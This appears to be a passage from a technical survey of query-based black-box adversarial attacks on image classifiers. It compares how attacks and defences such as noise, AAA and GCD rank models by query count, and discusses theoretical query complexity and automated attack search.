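At an l2 bound of 2.5, SignHunter fools almost no images, while Square Attack fools nearly all of them. SignHunter fails mainly because its l2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each changes by 2.5 / √784, or about 0.09, which is well within the 0.3 that the network was trained to resist. Square Attack can concentrate the same l2 length in a small area, for example by changing 25 pixels by 0.5 each, which exceeds the changes used in training.

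PGD fails for a different reason, gradient masking. For example, a network might first turn every pixel fully black or fully white, with the threshold at 0.5. Moving a pixel from 0.10 to 0.11 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but moving it to 0.60 turns it from black to white and can change the output. An attack that makes large changes and checks the result can therefore succeed where one that follows the gradient, or estimates it with small probes, fails.

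Gradient masking can also change which of two models looks harder to fool. Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing are broken defences that restrict a network's scores during training. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked both on MNIST, with an l-infinity bound of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16/255. Higher accuracy under attack again means a harder model.

| Data set and defence | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
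|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing is harder to fool than logit pairing under every attack. The same is true on MNIST except under Square Attack, for which logit pairing is slightly harder. Against logit pairing, Bandits does much better than SignHunter on MNIST but much worse on CIFAR-10.

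### Models that answer at random

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with several attacks. Three of the attacks used scores and were allowed up to 20,000 queries per image: NES, SPSA (another gradient-estimation attack) and NATTACK, which learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to work. The table gives the accuracy of six classifiers at an l-infinity bound of 8/255. BIM is a white-box attack similar to PGD.

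| Classifier | NES | SPSA | NATTACK | BIM (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE (random noise inside the network) | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 23.5% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| Convex (training with a provable guarantee) | 44.0% | 39.7% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| ADP (several networks combined) | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
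| JPEG compression | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

RSE, the only one of the six classifiers with randomized output, is also the only one whose rank changes relative to the others. It leads by 13 percentage points under NES, ties for second under NATTACK and falls to fourth under BIM. The other five keep the same order under all four attacks. The two classifiers left out of the table fell to 0.0% under every attack.

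Dong and colleagues think that RSE's random predictions make the gradient estimates useless. The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler defence, which adds fresh noise to every picture it receives. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, point out that query attacks only work as intended if each answer is for the exact picture sent. Even slight noise means it isn't, yet the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes the same defence as returning the answer for x + νv, where x is the picture sent, v is Gaussian noise and ν is the size of the noise.

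For a pair of NES queries, the measured slope along the pattern u becomes

**[L(x + σu + νv₁) − L(x − σu + νv₂)] / 2σ ≈ g · u + (ν / 2σ) × g · (v₁ − v₂)**

The first term on the right is the slope that the attacker wants, with a typical size of |g|. The second is an error from the defender's noise, with a typical size of |g| × ν / (√2 × σ). With NES's probe size of 0.001 and noise of 0.01, the error is about seven times the slope. The attacker then needs about 51 times as many pairs to get the same cosine with the true gradient, so a step that used 50 queries would need about 2,550.

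Noise hides large changes to an image less than small ones. Noise of size 0.01 has ten times the l2 length of an NES probe. A Square Attack update that covers 5% of the image and changes each value there by 0.1 is about 2.2 times as long as the noise, so its effect on the score is easier to detect. The later, smaller squares lose this advantage. A similar difference may explain why NATTACK did better than NES against RSE, if NATTACK's perturbations spread more widely than NES's small probes.

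With a random defence, the query count T varies from run to run even when the picture, the attack and its seed are fixed, because the attacker cannot fix the defender's noise. Some successes may not be repeatable either, since the same picture can get the wrong label on one query and the right one on the next.

### Higher counts or fewer successes

Zheng and colleagues compared random input noise with adversarial training as defenses against targeted l-infinity attacks on ImageNet, with a bound of 0.03 and a budget of 100,000 queries. Noise mainly raised the query count, and the attacks' success rates stayed the same or fell slightly. Adversarial training sharply lowered success rates but kept query counts close to those for the undefended ResNet-50.

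Adversarial training can leave the average query count unchanged because two effects offset each other. It makes easy images harder, which raises their counts, and it leaves many of the hard images with no adversarial example within the bound, which removes them from the average. Noise, by contrast, doesn't change the underlying classifier or its boundary, so an attacker who makes enough queries can still find an adversarial example. The table illustrates this with invented counts for four images.

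| | Undefended | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 90 | 900 | 300 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Image 3 | 400 | 4,000 | never |
| Image 4 | 910 | 9,100 | never |
| Budget of 100,000: average, success rate | 400, 100% | 4,000, 100% | 400, 50% |
| Budget of 1,000: average, success rate | 400, 100% | 900, 25% | 400, 50% |

At the larger budget, noise looks like the better defence by query count, but adversarial training looks better by success rate. At the smaller budget, noise looks better on both measures.

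Real results with a small query budget show a similar change. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) stopped every attack after 1,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, input noise cut the success rate of the l-infinity version of Bandits from 98.0% to 41.5%, while its average query count stayed at 186.

Attacks still differ in how well they cope with a defence. In the 100,000-query test, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed to fool any images, while RayS and SFA fooled more than 70% against every defence. A defence can therefore look much stronger when tested with Sign-OPT than with RayS. MCG, a score-based attack, lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate compared with the undefended ResNet-50.

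### Scores that point the wrong way

Other defences change the scores that the model returns but keep its label. One of them, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), makes small changes in the loss appear to go in the wrong direction, while larger changes still appear roughly correct. Suppose the correct label's true lead over the next label falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The defence might report a rise from 1.0 to 1.5. An attack that keeps only changes that appear to reduce the lead would then reject this one, even though it helped.

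In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, AAA sharply cut the success of score-based attacks within few queries. It does not protect against decision-based attacks, because these do not use the scores. AAA can therefore make a model much harder to fool with Square Attack but no harder to fool with RayS.

Javeri and colleagues tested AAA alongside other defences on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. RLS multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor. GCD, their own method, adjusts the returned probabilities so that their gradient points away from the true gradient. The table shows attack success rates within 1,000 queries, so lower numbers mean a harder target. The BruSLe attack replaces a limited number of pixels.

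| Defence | Bandits, l2 | Bandits, l-infinity | Square, l2 | Square, l-infinity | SignHunter, l-infinity | BruSLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 11.6% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| RLS | 4.2% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 3.3% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| GCD | 0.9% | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

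Every row uses the same underlying classifier. AAA beats RLS in three columns and RLS beats AAA in the other three, so which one looks stronger depends on the attack, and even on which version of Bandits is used. Input noise does nothing to stop BruSLe, which fits the idea that noise hides small changes better than large ones. GCD comes first in five of the six columns, though the comparison comes from the paper that introduced it. On a ViT-B/16, AAA did better than GCD against both versions of Square Attack and against SignHunter.

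Attacks adapted to the defences also rank them differently. Javeri and colleagues ran two modified versions of Square Attack on the ViT-B/16. One, based on expectation over transformation, averages repeated answers to cancel randomness. It succeeded on 36.2% of images against RLS and 21.9% against AAA. The other, Pendulum, succeeded on 23.6% against RLS and 40.5% against AAA.

Dividing the average query count by the success rate can also be seriously misleading for models with these defences. On the undefended ResNet-18, the l-infinity version of Square Attack averaged 112 queries with a 99.4% success rate, which gives a ratio of 113. With GCD, the average fell to 11 queries and the success rate to 30.7%, which gives a ratio of 36. By this measure, the defended model looks about three times easier to fool, although the attack fails on more than two-thirds of the images. The average probably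 fell because the attack succeeds almost at once on the easiest images and makes little progress on the rest.

### Attacks with surrogates

Surrogates are another source of disagreement between attacks, because the success of an attack that uses them depends on how closely the target resembles them. Djilani and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained ImageNet models of increasing size, with an l-infinity bound of 4/255, and used the AutoAttack collection as the reference.

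| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Square Attack | 20.6% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| SignFlip (decision-based) | 4.6% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| TREMBA (with surrogates) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BASES (with surrogates) | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The first four attacks all succeed most often on ResNet-18 and least often on WideResNet-50-2. BASES and most of the pure transfer attacks in the same test succeed most often on ResNet-50. BASES's success rates differ by only about half a percentage point between models, so this reversal is modest.

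The attacks' rankings differ more for a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of nine models for robustness under AutoAttack, but BASES and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much simpler adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary network is the weak point, because it resembles the ordinary surrogates these attacks use.

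Changing the perturbation bound can also change the ranking of defended models, even when the attack stays the same. Dong and colleagues found TRADES more accurate than PGD-AT under white-box attacks at a bound of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that moving away from the standard bound changes the AutoAttack rank of nearly every defence tested.

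## Can any query count belong to the model alone?

The ranking of models by query count can change with the attack or the bound, so it is unclear what we can learn about any one model from its count. One answer is that we learn nothing, because the count describes the attack. Another is that counts from one fixed attack can be used to compare models, as a standard crash test is used to compare cars. A more ambitious answer is that the smallest count over all possible attacks is a property of the model, because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

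### Does the count describe only the attack?

The best argument for this view is that an attacker can change the count without changing the model. Replacing Bandits with Square Attack lowered the average on ResNet-50 from 727 queries to 73. The 727 figure therefore reflects the choice of attack as well as ResNet-50's robustness.

A query count depends on the model as well as the attack. Square Attack, for example, averaged 197 queries on Inception v3 and 31 on VGG-16-BN. A single count is little evidence about either the attack or the model, but comparing the same attack's counts on several models may show how the models differ.

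### One attack as a yardstick

If researchers change only the model, any difference in the query count must come from the models. The count belongs to the model in this limited sense. For example, if Square Attack with seed 1 fools model A on a particular image after 400 queries, that is a fact about model A, and it stays true whatever later attacks achieve.

This fact may not matter much to anyone who deploys the model, because they want to know how it will hold up against an attacker who is free to choose the attack. A developer can raise the count for one attack by countering its method, without protecting the model from other attacks. The AAA defence, for example, raises the count for attacks that rely on scores but doesn't affect label-only attacks.

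A fixed attack is most useful for comparing models when they are similar and have no defences aimed at it. Even then, the measured agreement between attacks supports ranking the models by difficulty better than it supports estimating how many times harder one is to attack than another.

### The smallest count over all attacks

Taking a minimum seems to remove the attacker's choices. The shortest road between two towns doesn't depend on who is driving, and the smallest query count shouldn't depend on who is attacking. For one model and one picture x, with the bound and goal fixed, define

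**Q(model, x) = the minimum of T(model, x) over all attacks**

This is the query complexity for the widest possible class of attacks. Suppose that adding a perturbation δ*, within the bound, to the skiing photograph makes the model answer "snowmobile". One possible attack is a program that adds δ* to the photograph and sends the result. It succeeds on its first query without searching.

Q is therefore 1 for every picture that has an adversarial example within the bound, and infinite for every other picture, because no attack on it can succeed. Q does belong to the model alone, but it shows only whether an adversarial example exists, not how hard it is to find. White-box attacks already try to establish whether one exists.

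Averaging the query count over many pictures doesn't make it independent of the attack, because the attack program can contain a table of perturbations that work on those pictures. If each perturbation moves every colour value by the full epsilon, the table needs one sign per value, which is 150,528 bits, or about 19 kilobytes, per picture. A 19-megabyte file would hold the perturbations for 1,000 test pictures, and an attack that used it would average one query on them.

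Banning attacks that contain the answer would be difficult because it is hard to say which ones do, and even a random seed can contain it. Suppose one random striped pattern in 100 fools a model on a given picture. Someone who tries seeds in turn will need about 100 on average to find one that works on the first query. They could then publish an ordinary run of Square Attack with that seed and a query count of 1, and nothing in the code would look like knowledge of the model.

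Some legitimate attacks also reuse what they have learned. *You Only Query Once* (2021) builds universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to work on many pictures, and sends at most one or two queries near any one picture while building them. Once an attacker has such a pattern, trying it on a new picture takes one query. The pattern may reflect photographs in general or the target model in particular, and anyone banning prior knowledge of the model would have to separate the two.

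### The same problem with hash functions

Cryptographers have a similar problem with hash functions. A hash function such as SHA-1 turns a string of any length into an n-bit string. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same output, and a hash function is good if nobody can find a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more strings of up to n bits than possible outputs.

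For any given hash function, some short, fast program prints a collision, because the program can have one "hardwired in" (Rogaway, 2007, *Formalizing Human Ignorance*). So no fixed hash function can satisfy the requirement that no efficient program outputs a collision. In this account, SHA-1 is protected because people don't know which program to write.

The usual fix is to replace the single function with a large family of functions, each with its own key. The program receives a random key and must find a collision for that key's function. A collision stored in advance helps only with the keys for which it works. Rogaway objects that this misdescribes practice, since SHA-1 is one fixed function and its designers never indicated that they had picked it at random.

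His own solution keeps the function fixed and changes what the theorems state. For example, a theorem about a signature scheme gives an explicit procedure that turns any method of breaking the scheme into a method of finding collisions. If nobody knows how to find collisions, nobody knows how to break the scheme.

Explicit procedures of this kind can also compare some classifiers. Because AAA keeps every label, any label-only attack, existing or future, needs exactly as many queries with the defence as without it. This comparison doesn't require a minimum over attacks. But it relies on the two models giving identical labels, and ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN have no similar relationship.

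The repair with a family of functions suits classifiers better than SHA-1. There may be no one who knows a collision for a hash function, but the owner of a classifier can usually compute adversarial examples from its gradient, so only outsiders don't know them. The family can also reflect real randomness, because developers train networks from random initial weights on a sample of the available data.

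### Averages over a class of models

Let F be the set of models that the target might be, as far as the attacker knows. The repaired definitions are

**worst case: the minimum over attacks of the largest T over all models in F**

**average case: the minimum over attacks of the average T over the models in F**

The attacker has to choose the attack before learning which member of F is the target, so a stored perturbation helps only against the models it fools.

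In an invented example, there are eight possible perturbations and eight equally likely models, and each model is fooled by a different one of the perturbations. For any single model, the minimum query count over all attacks is 1, because some attack tries the right perturbation first. An attacker who sees only labels and doesn't know which model is the target can do no better than try the perturbations one by one, which takes 8 queries in the worst case and 4.5 on average.

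If the attacker learns that the target is one of four particular models, the maximum falls to 4 queries and the average to 2.5. If the attacker instead receives scores that show whether the right perturbation comes earlier or later in the list, binary search finds it among all eight in at most 4 queries and about 2.6 on average. The target is the same network in all three calculations. The repaired count is well defined, but it depends on the class of models and the form of the answers.

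### What Głuch and Urbanke proved

Głuch and Urbanke (2020) use this kind of repair in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. In their setting, a learning algorithm trains a binary classifier on m random examples. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct label of every input, and lacks only the training sample. With that sample, an attacker facing a deterministic algorithm could rebuild the classifier and would need no queries.

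The attacker asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier's labels, then has to state a rule that moves every possible input by at most epsilon, and can make no further queries. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, for at least 99% of training samples, fool the classifier on at least half as many inputs as an attacker who knew the classifier completely. This number differs from T, which counts the queries on one picture. Głuch and Urbanke mention that how many queries it takes to attack a single given point is also a valid question.

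Their main theorem gives a lower limit. Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers against which any single rule works well enough, and let κ be the allowed probability of failure. Then

**q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ) / s]**

The lower bound comes from counting the possible outcomes. After q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q rules. Each rule works on at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they cover at most a share 2^q × s of the classifiers. For the attacker to succeed with probability 1 − κ, this product must be at least 1 − κ. If the best single rule works on one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

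The limit grows very slowly as s shrinks. Proving that an attack needs 1,000 queries would require an s of about 1 in 10^301.

For one simple learning method, Głuch and Urbanke do prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. The data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each label, and the classifier gives every point the label of its nearest training example. Its boundary in one place depends only on the examples nearby, so queries about one stretch reveal almost nothing about the next. The result applies to attacks that achieve a fixed share of the greatest possible damage, and that share may be higher than one half.

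If the learning method instead fits a straight line to the same data, two binary searches find two points on the line, which determine the whole boundary, however many training examples there were. A support vector machine, which puts the line as far as possible from both classes, has no adversarial examples at this bound when there is enough data. Its query complexity is then zero, because the attack only has to succeed on half of the attackable inputs, and there are none. A low query complexity can therefore mean that a classifier is very easy to attack or that it is impossible to attack, and only the share of attackable inputs shows which is true.

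Another result concerns small networks with quadratic activations, trained to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The networks' decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect an attack to need at most on the order of d² queries. They also argue that it needs at least on the order of d queries, but they prove this only for a simplified pattern of errors. Its extension to the actual networks is a conjecture.

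### How far this is from trained networks

These results have little bearing on ordinary image classifiers. The lower limit is high only when no single rule works against many of the possible classifiers, but Square Attack's initial stripes, which do not depend on the network, already fool VGG-16-BN on about half of the images at an l-infinity bound of 0.05. If VGG networks trained on fresh samples behave the same way, the query complexity as Głuch and Urbanke define it is zero or close to zero at this bound, even though the average T is 31.

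One of their theorems links the limit to accuracy and looks more promising for practical use. If a classifier has error rate δ and a share η of its inputs has adversarial examples, then under certain conditions

**q ≥ log₂[η / (3Cδ)]**

C limits how unevenly the errors may be spread across points. Any point the attacker can reach may get the wrong label in at most a fraction Cδ of training runs. With C = 1, an error rate of 1% and adversarial examples for every input, the bound is about 5 queries. Głuch and Urbanke quote an error rate of 10^−20 for a quadratic network on the spheres, which would raise the bound to about 64 queries if half of the inputs had adversarial examples.

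Real networks probably don't meet the condition on C. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, so some perturbed pictures fool a large share of them. If one picture fools the networks from half of all training runs, Cδ must be at least 0.5, and the formula gives a negative number.

The counting argument is also weaker when the attacker sees scores. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas a list of 1,000 scores stored in 32 bits each can carry up to 32,000 bits. A minimum of 1,000 queries with yes-or-no answers could therefore fall to a single query with scores. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a general form of this relation for attacks on language models, in which the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks about the target. It too assumes a prior distribution over what the target might be.

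### What dimension-dependent limits say

Optimization theory has a similar, older notion called oracle complexity, which Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin developed in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (English edition, 1983). A method tries to minimize an unknown function by querying an oracle for its value or gradient at chosen points. The oracle complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of queries with which some method can reach a stated accuracy on every function in the class. This is the worst-case definition above, with functions in place of classifiers.

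Many of these limits grow with the number of dimensions d when the oracle returns only values. A linear loss shows why. Suppose the attacker knows that the gradient is constant but considers every direction equally likely. After m measured slopes, the best guess has a cosine of about √(m/d), as with NES. Under an l2 bound of ε, if the nearest misclassified picture is at distance h, the attack needs a cosine of at least h/ε. The number of slopes is then about

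**m ≈ d × (h / ε)²**

For 150,528 colour values, an l2 bound of 5 and a distance of 0.5, the attack measures about 1,500 slopes. Each slope takes one query once the starting score is known. No attack needs far fewer queries on average over this class of models.

Suppose the attacker searches over tiles, as Bandits does. Tiles of 8 by 8 pixels leave 2,352 values. If the tile-averaged gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one, about 94 slopes are enough. An attacker with a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's needs no slopes and can succeed on the first query. The number of slopes needed falls from 1,500 to 94 to zero while the model, the picture and the bound stay the same.

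A limit that grows with d therefore means that an attacker who knows only the class must expect some of its members to require many queries. It doesn't mean that a particular network with 150,528 inputs is harder to fool than one with 3,072. A class can also be much too broad to be informative. If it contains every function whose slope stays below some ceiling, the number of queries needed to find the highest point grows exponentially with the dimension. Square Attack's low counts show that this worst case has little to do with trained networks.

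### The best of several attacks

Researchers can run several attacks, tune each one, and take the lowest count as an upper limit on the number of queries needed to fool the model. If one attack needs 60 queries, an attacker who knows that attack needs no more than 60. If the lowest count is 5,000, there may still be an untried attack that needs far fewer.

The table below gives invented average query counts for two models. All three attacks succeed on every picture, and attack R appears a year after P and Q.

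| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 900 |
| Q | 300 | 700 |
| **Lowest of P and Q** | **300** | **700** |
| R | 250 | 60 |
| **Lowest of P, Q and R** | **250** | **60** |

With attacks P and Q, model B looks more than twice as hard to fool as model A. Adding R makes B look four times as easy to fool as A, although neither model has changed. Perhaps P and Q both estimate gradients with small probes, which work poorly on B, while R makes large changes instead.

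P and Q misleadingly agreed on the order because they shared a weakness. A varied set of attacks protects against this better than a large set of similar ones. The new order could also change. The table shows that A can be fooled in at most 250 queries and B in at most 60, but these upper limits don't establish which model can be fooled in fewer, since a fourth attack might fool A in 20.

The comparison also requires that the models have been attacked with equal effort. Each additional attack can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a model that many people have attacked tends to have a lower minimum than a new defence that only its developers have tested.

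Taking the lowest count separately for each picture can also understate the queries an attacker needs, because the attacker doesn't know beforehand which attack will be quickest. Suppose attacks P, Q and R would need 900, 300 and 40 queries on one picture. An attacker who alternates between the three, one query at a time, succeeds after at most 120 queries, three times the lowest count. With k attacks, the total is at most k times the lowest count, which is the safer figure to report as an upper limit.

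### How quickly the best count falls

The lowest query counts have fallen steeply before. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the NES attack in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* and claimed it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods. Later attacks needed far fewer queries than NES.

Query counts can sometimes be reduced a lot without a new idea. *SoK*, the survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues, re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses gradients from surrogate models to choose its probes. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF had compared it with Square Attack without surrogates. The survey gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way, first trying adversarial examples computed on the surrogates, then running Square Attack on the pictures where those examples failed.

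| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The combination needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeds more often. If the first attempt takes one query and the pictures it fails on are of ordinary difficulty, an average of 117 queries means that the surrogates' examples worked immediately on about 95% of the pictures. The idea of combining the two kinds of attack this way was published before ODS-RGF.

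Another experiment in *SoK* shows that running an attack designed for a harder setting can reveal that a best count is too high. An attacker who sees the top label and its score can ignore the score, so the minimum number of queries this attacker needs can't exceed the minimum for one who sees only the label. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, the survey's adaptation of Square Attack to top scores easily beat the previous best attack for that setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both. The previous best count was therefore higher than the number of queries needed to fool such a model.

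### Letting a computer search for attacks

Researchers can search for new attacks automatically instead of devising each one by hand. In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021) kept the outline of the Boundary Attack but left open the formula that proposes the next picture. A computer then assembled random formulas of up to 20 steps from ten basic operations, such as adding two vectors or computing a vector's length.

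The search generated about 125 billion formulas in 50 parallel runs. Quick checks removed all but 0.028% of them, rejecting formulas that, for example, ignored one of their inputs or moved the picture away from the original. The search then compared the rest on a very small classifier that only distinguished aeroplanes from cars. The winning formula uses 10 operations, compared with 20 for the Boundary Attack's.

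Fu and colleagues then ran the two best formulas against much larger classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including adversarially trained ones. Below about 5,000 queries, both formulas clearly beat three attacks designed by people, including the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT. Above that, Sign-OPT was slightly ahead. So at small budgets, a mostly random search found attacks that needed fewer queries than these three, even after specialists had spent several years on the problem.

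This search also suggests another way to keep stored answers out of an attack, which is to limit the attack's length. A formula of 20 basic operations is too short to store a perturbation of 150,528 values. The smallest query count that any such formula averages over many seeds is therefore meaningful for one fixed model. It still depends on the chosen operations, the maximum length and the outline around the formula, and allowing 30 steps might lower it. There are also too many formulas to find this minimum by brute force. Three of the 20 steps were set in advance, and choosing among ten kinds of operation for the other 17 gives 10^17 sequences, before counting which values each operation uses. The search's 125 billion formulas cover at most roughly a millionth of these.

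*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random search with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote and revised the formulas over 20 generations of ten candidates each. Each candidate's score was the average distance it reached within 8,000 queries on eight CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows the share of 1,000 pictures that the final attack and two older ones each brought within an l2 distance of 0.5 on a ResNet-18.

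| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

The new attack is the worst of the three at 5,000 queries and the best at 10,000. The search scored formulas by their distance at 8,000 queries, so it did not favour those that succeed early. The new attack lowers the best count in this table only for pictures that would have taken the older attacks several thousand queries.

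It is doubtful that the attack Guo and colleagues found by search lowers the best query count for models of this kind. HopSkipJump's median distance in their test was 2.02 after 2,500 queries, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 0.56 after 1,000 on another CIFAR-10 ResNet. The starting point may explain much of the gap, because Guo and colleagues started every attack from a picture with a different label instead of from the original blended with noise. They also ran the search on the same type of classifier that they later attacked, so their result is weaker evidence that the attack works well in general than success on other types of model would be.

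Automated search has since moved on to other targets. *Claudini* (2026) reports that it has produced state-of-the-art attack algorithms for language models.
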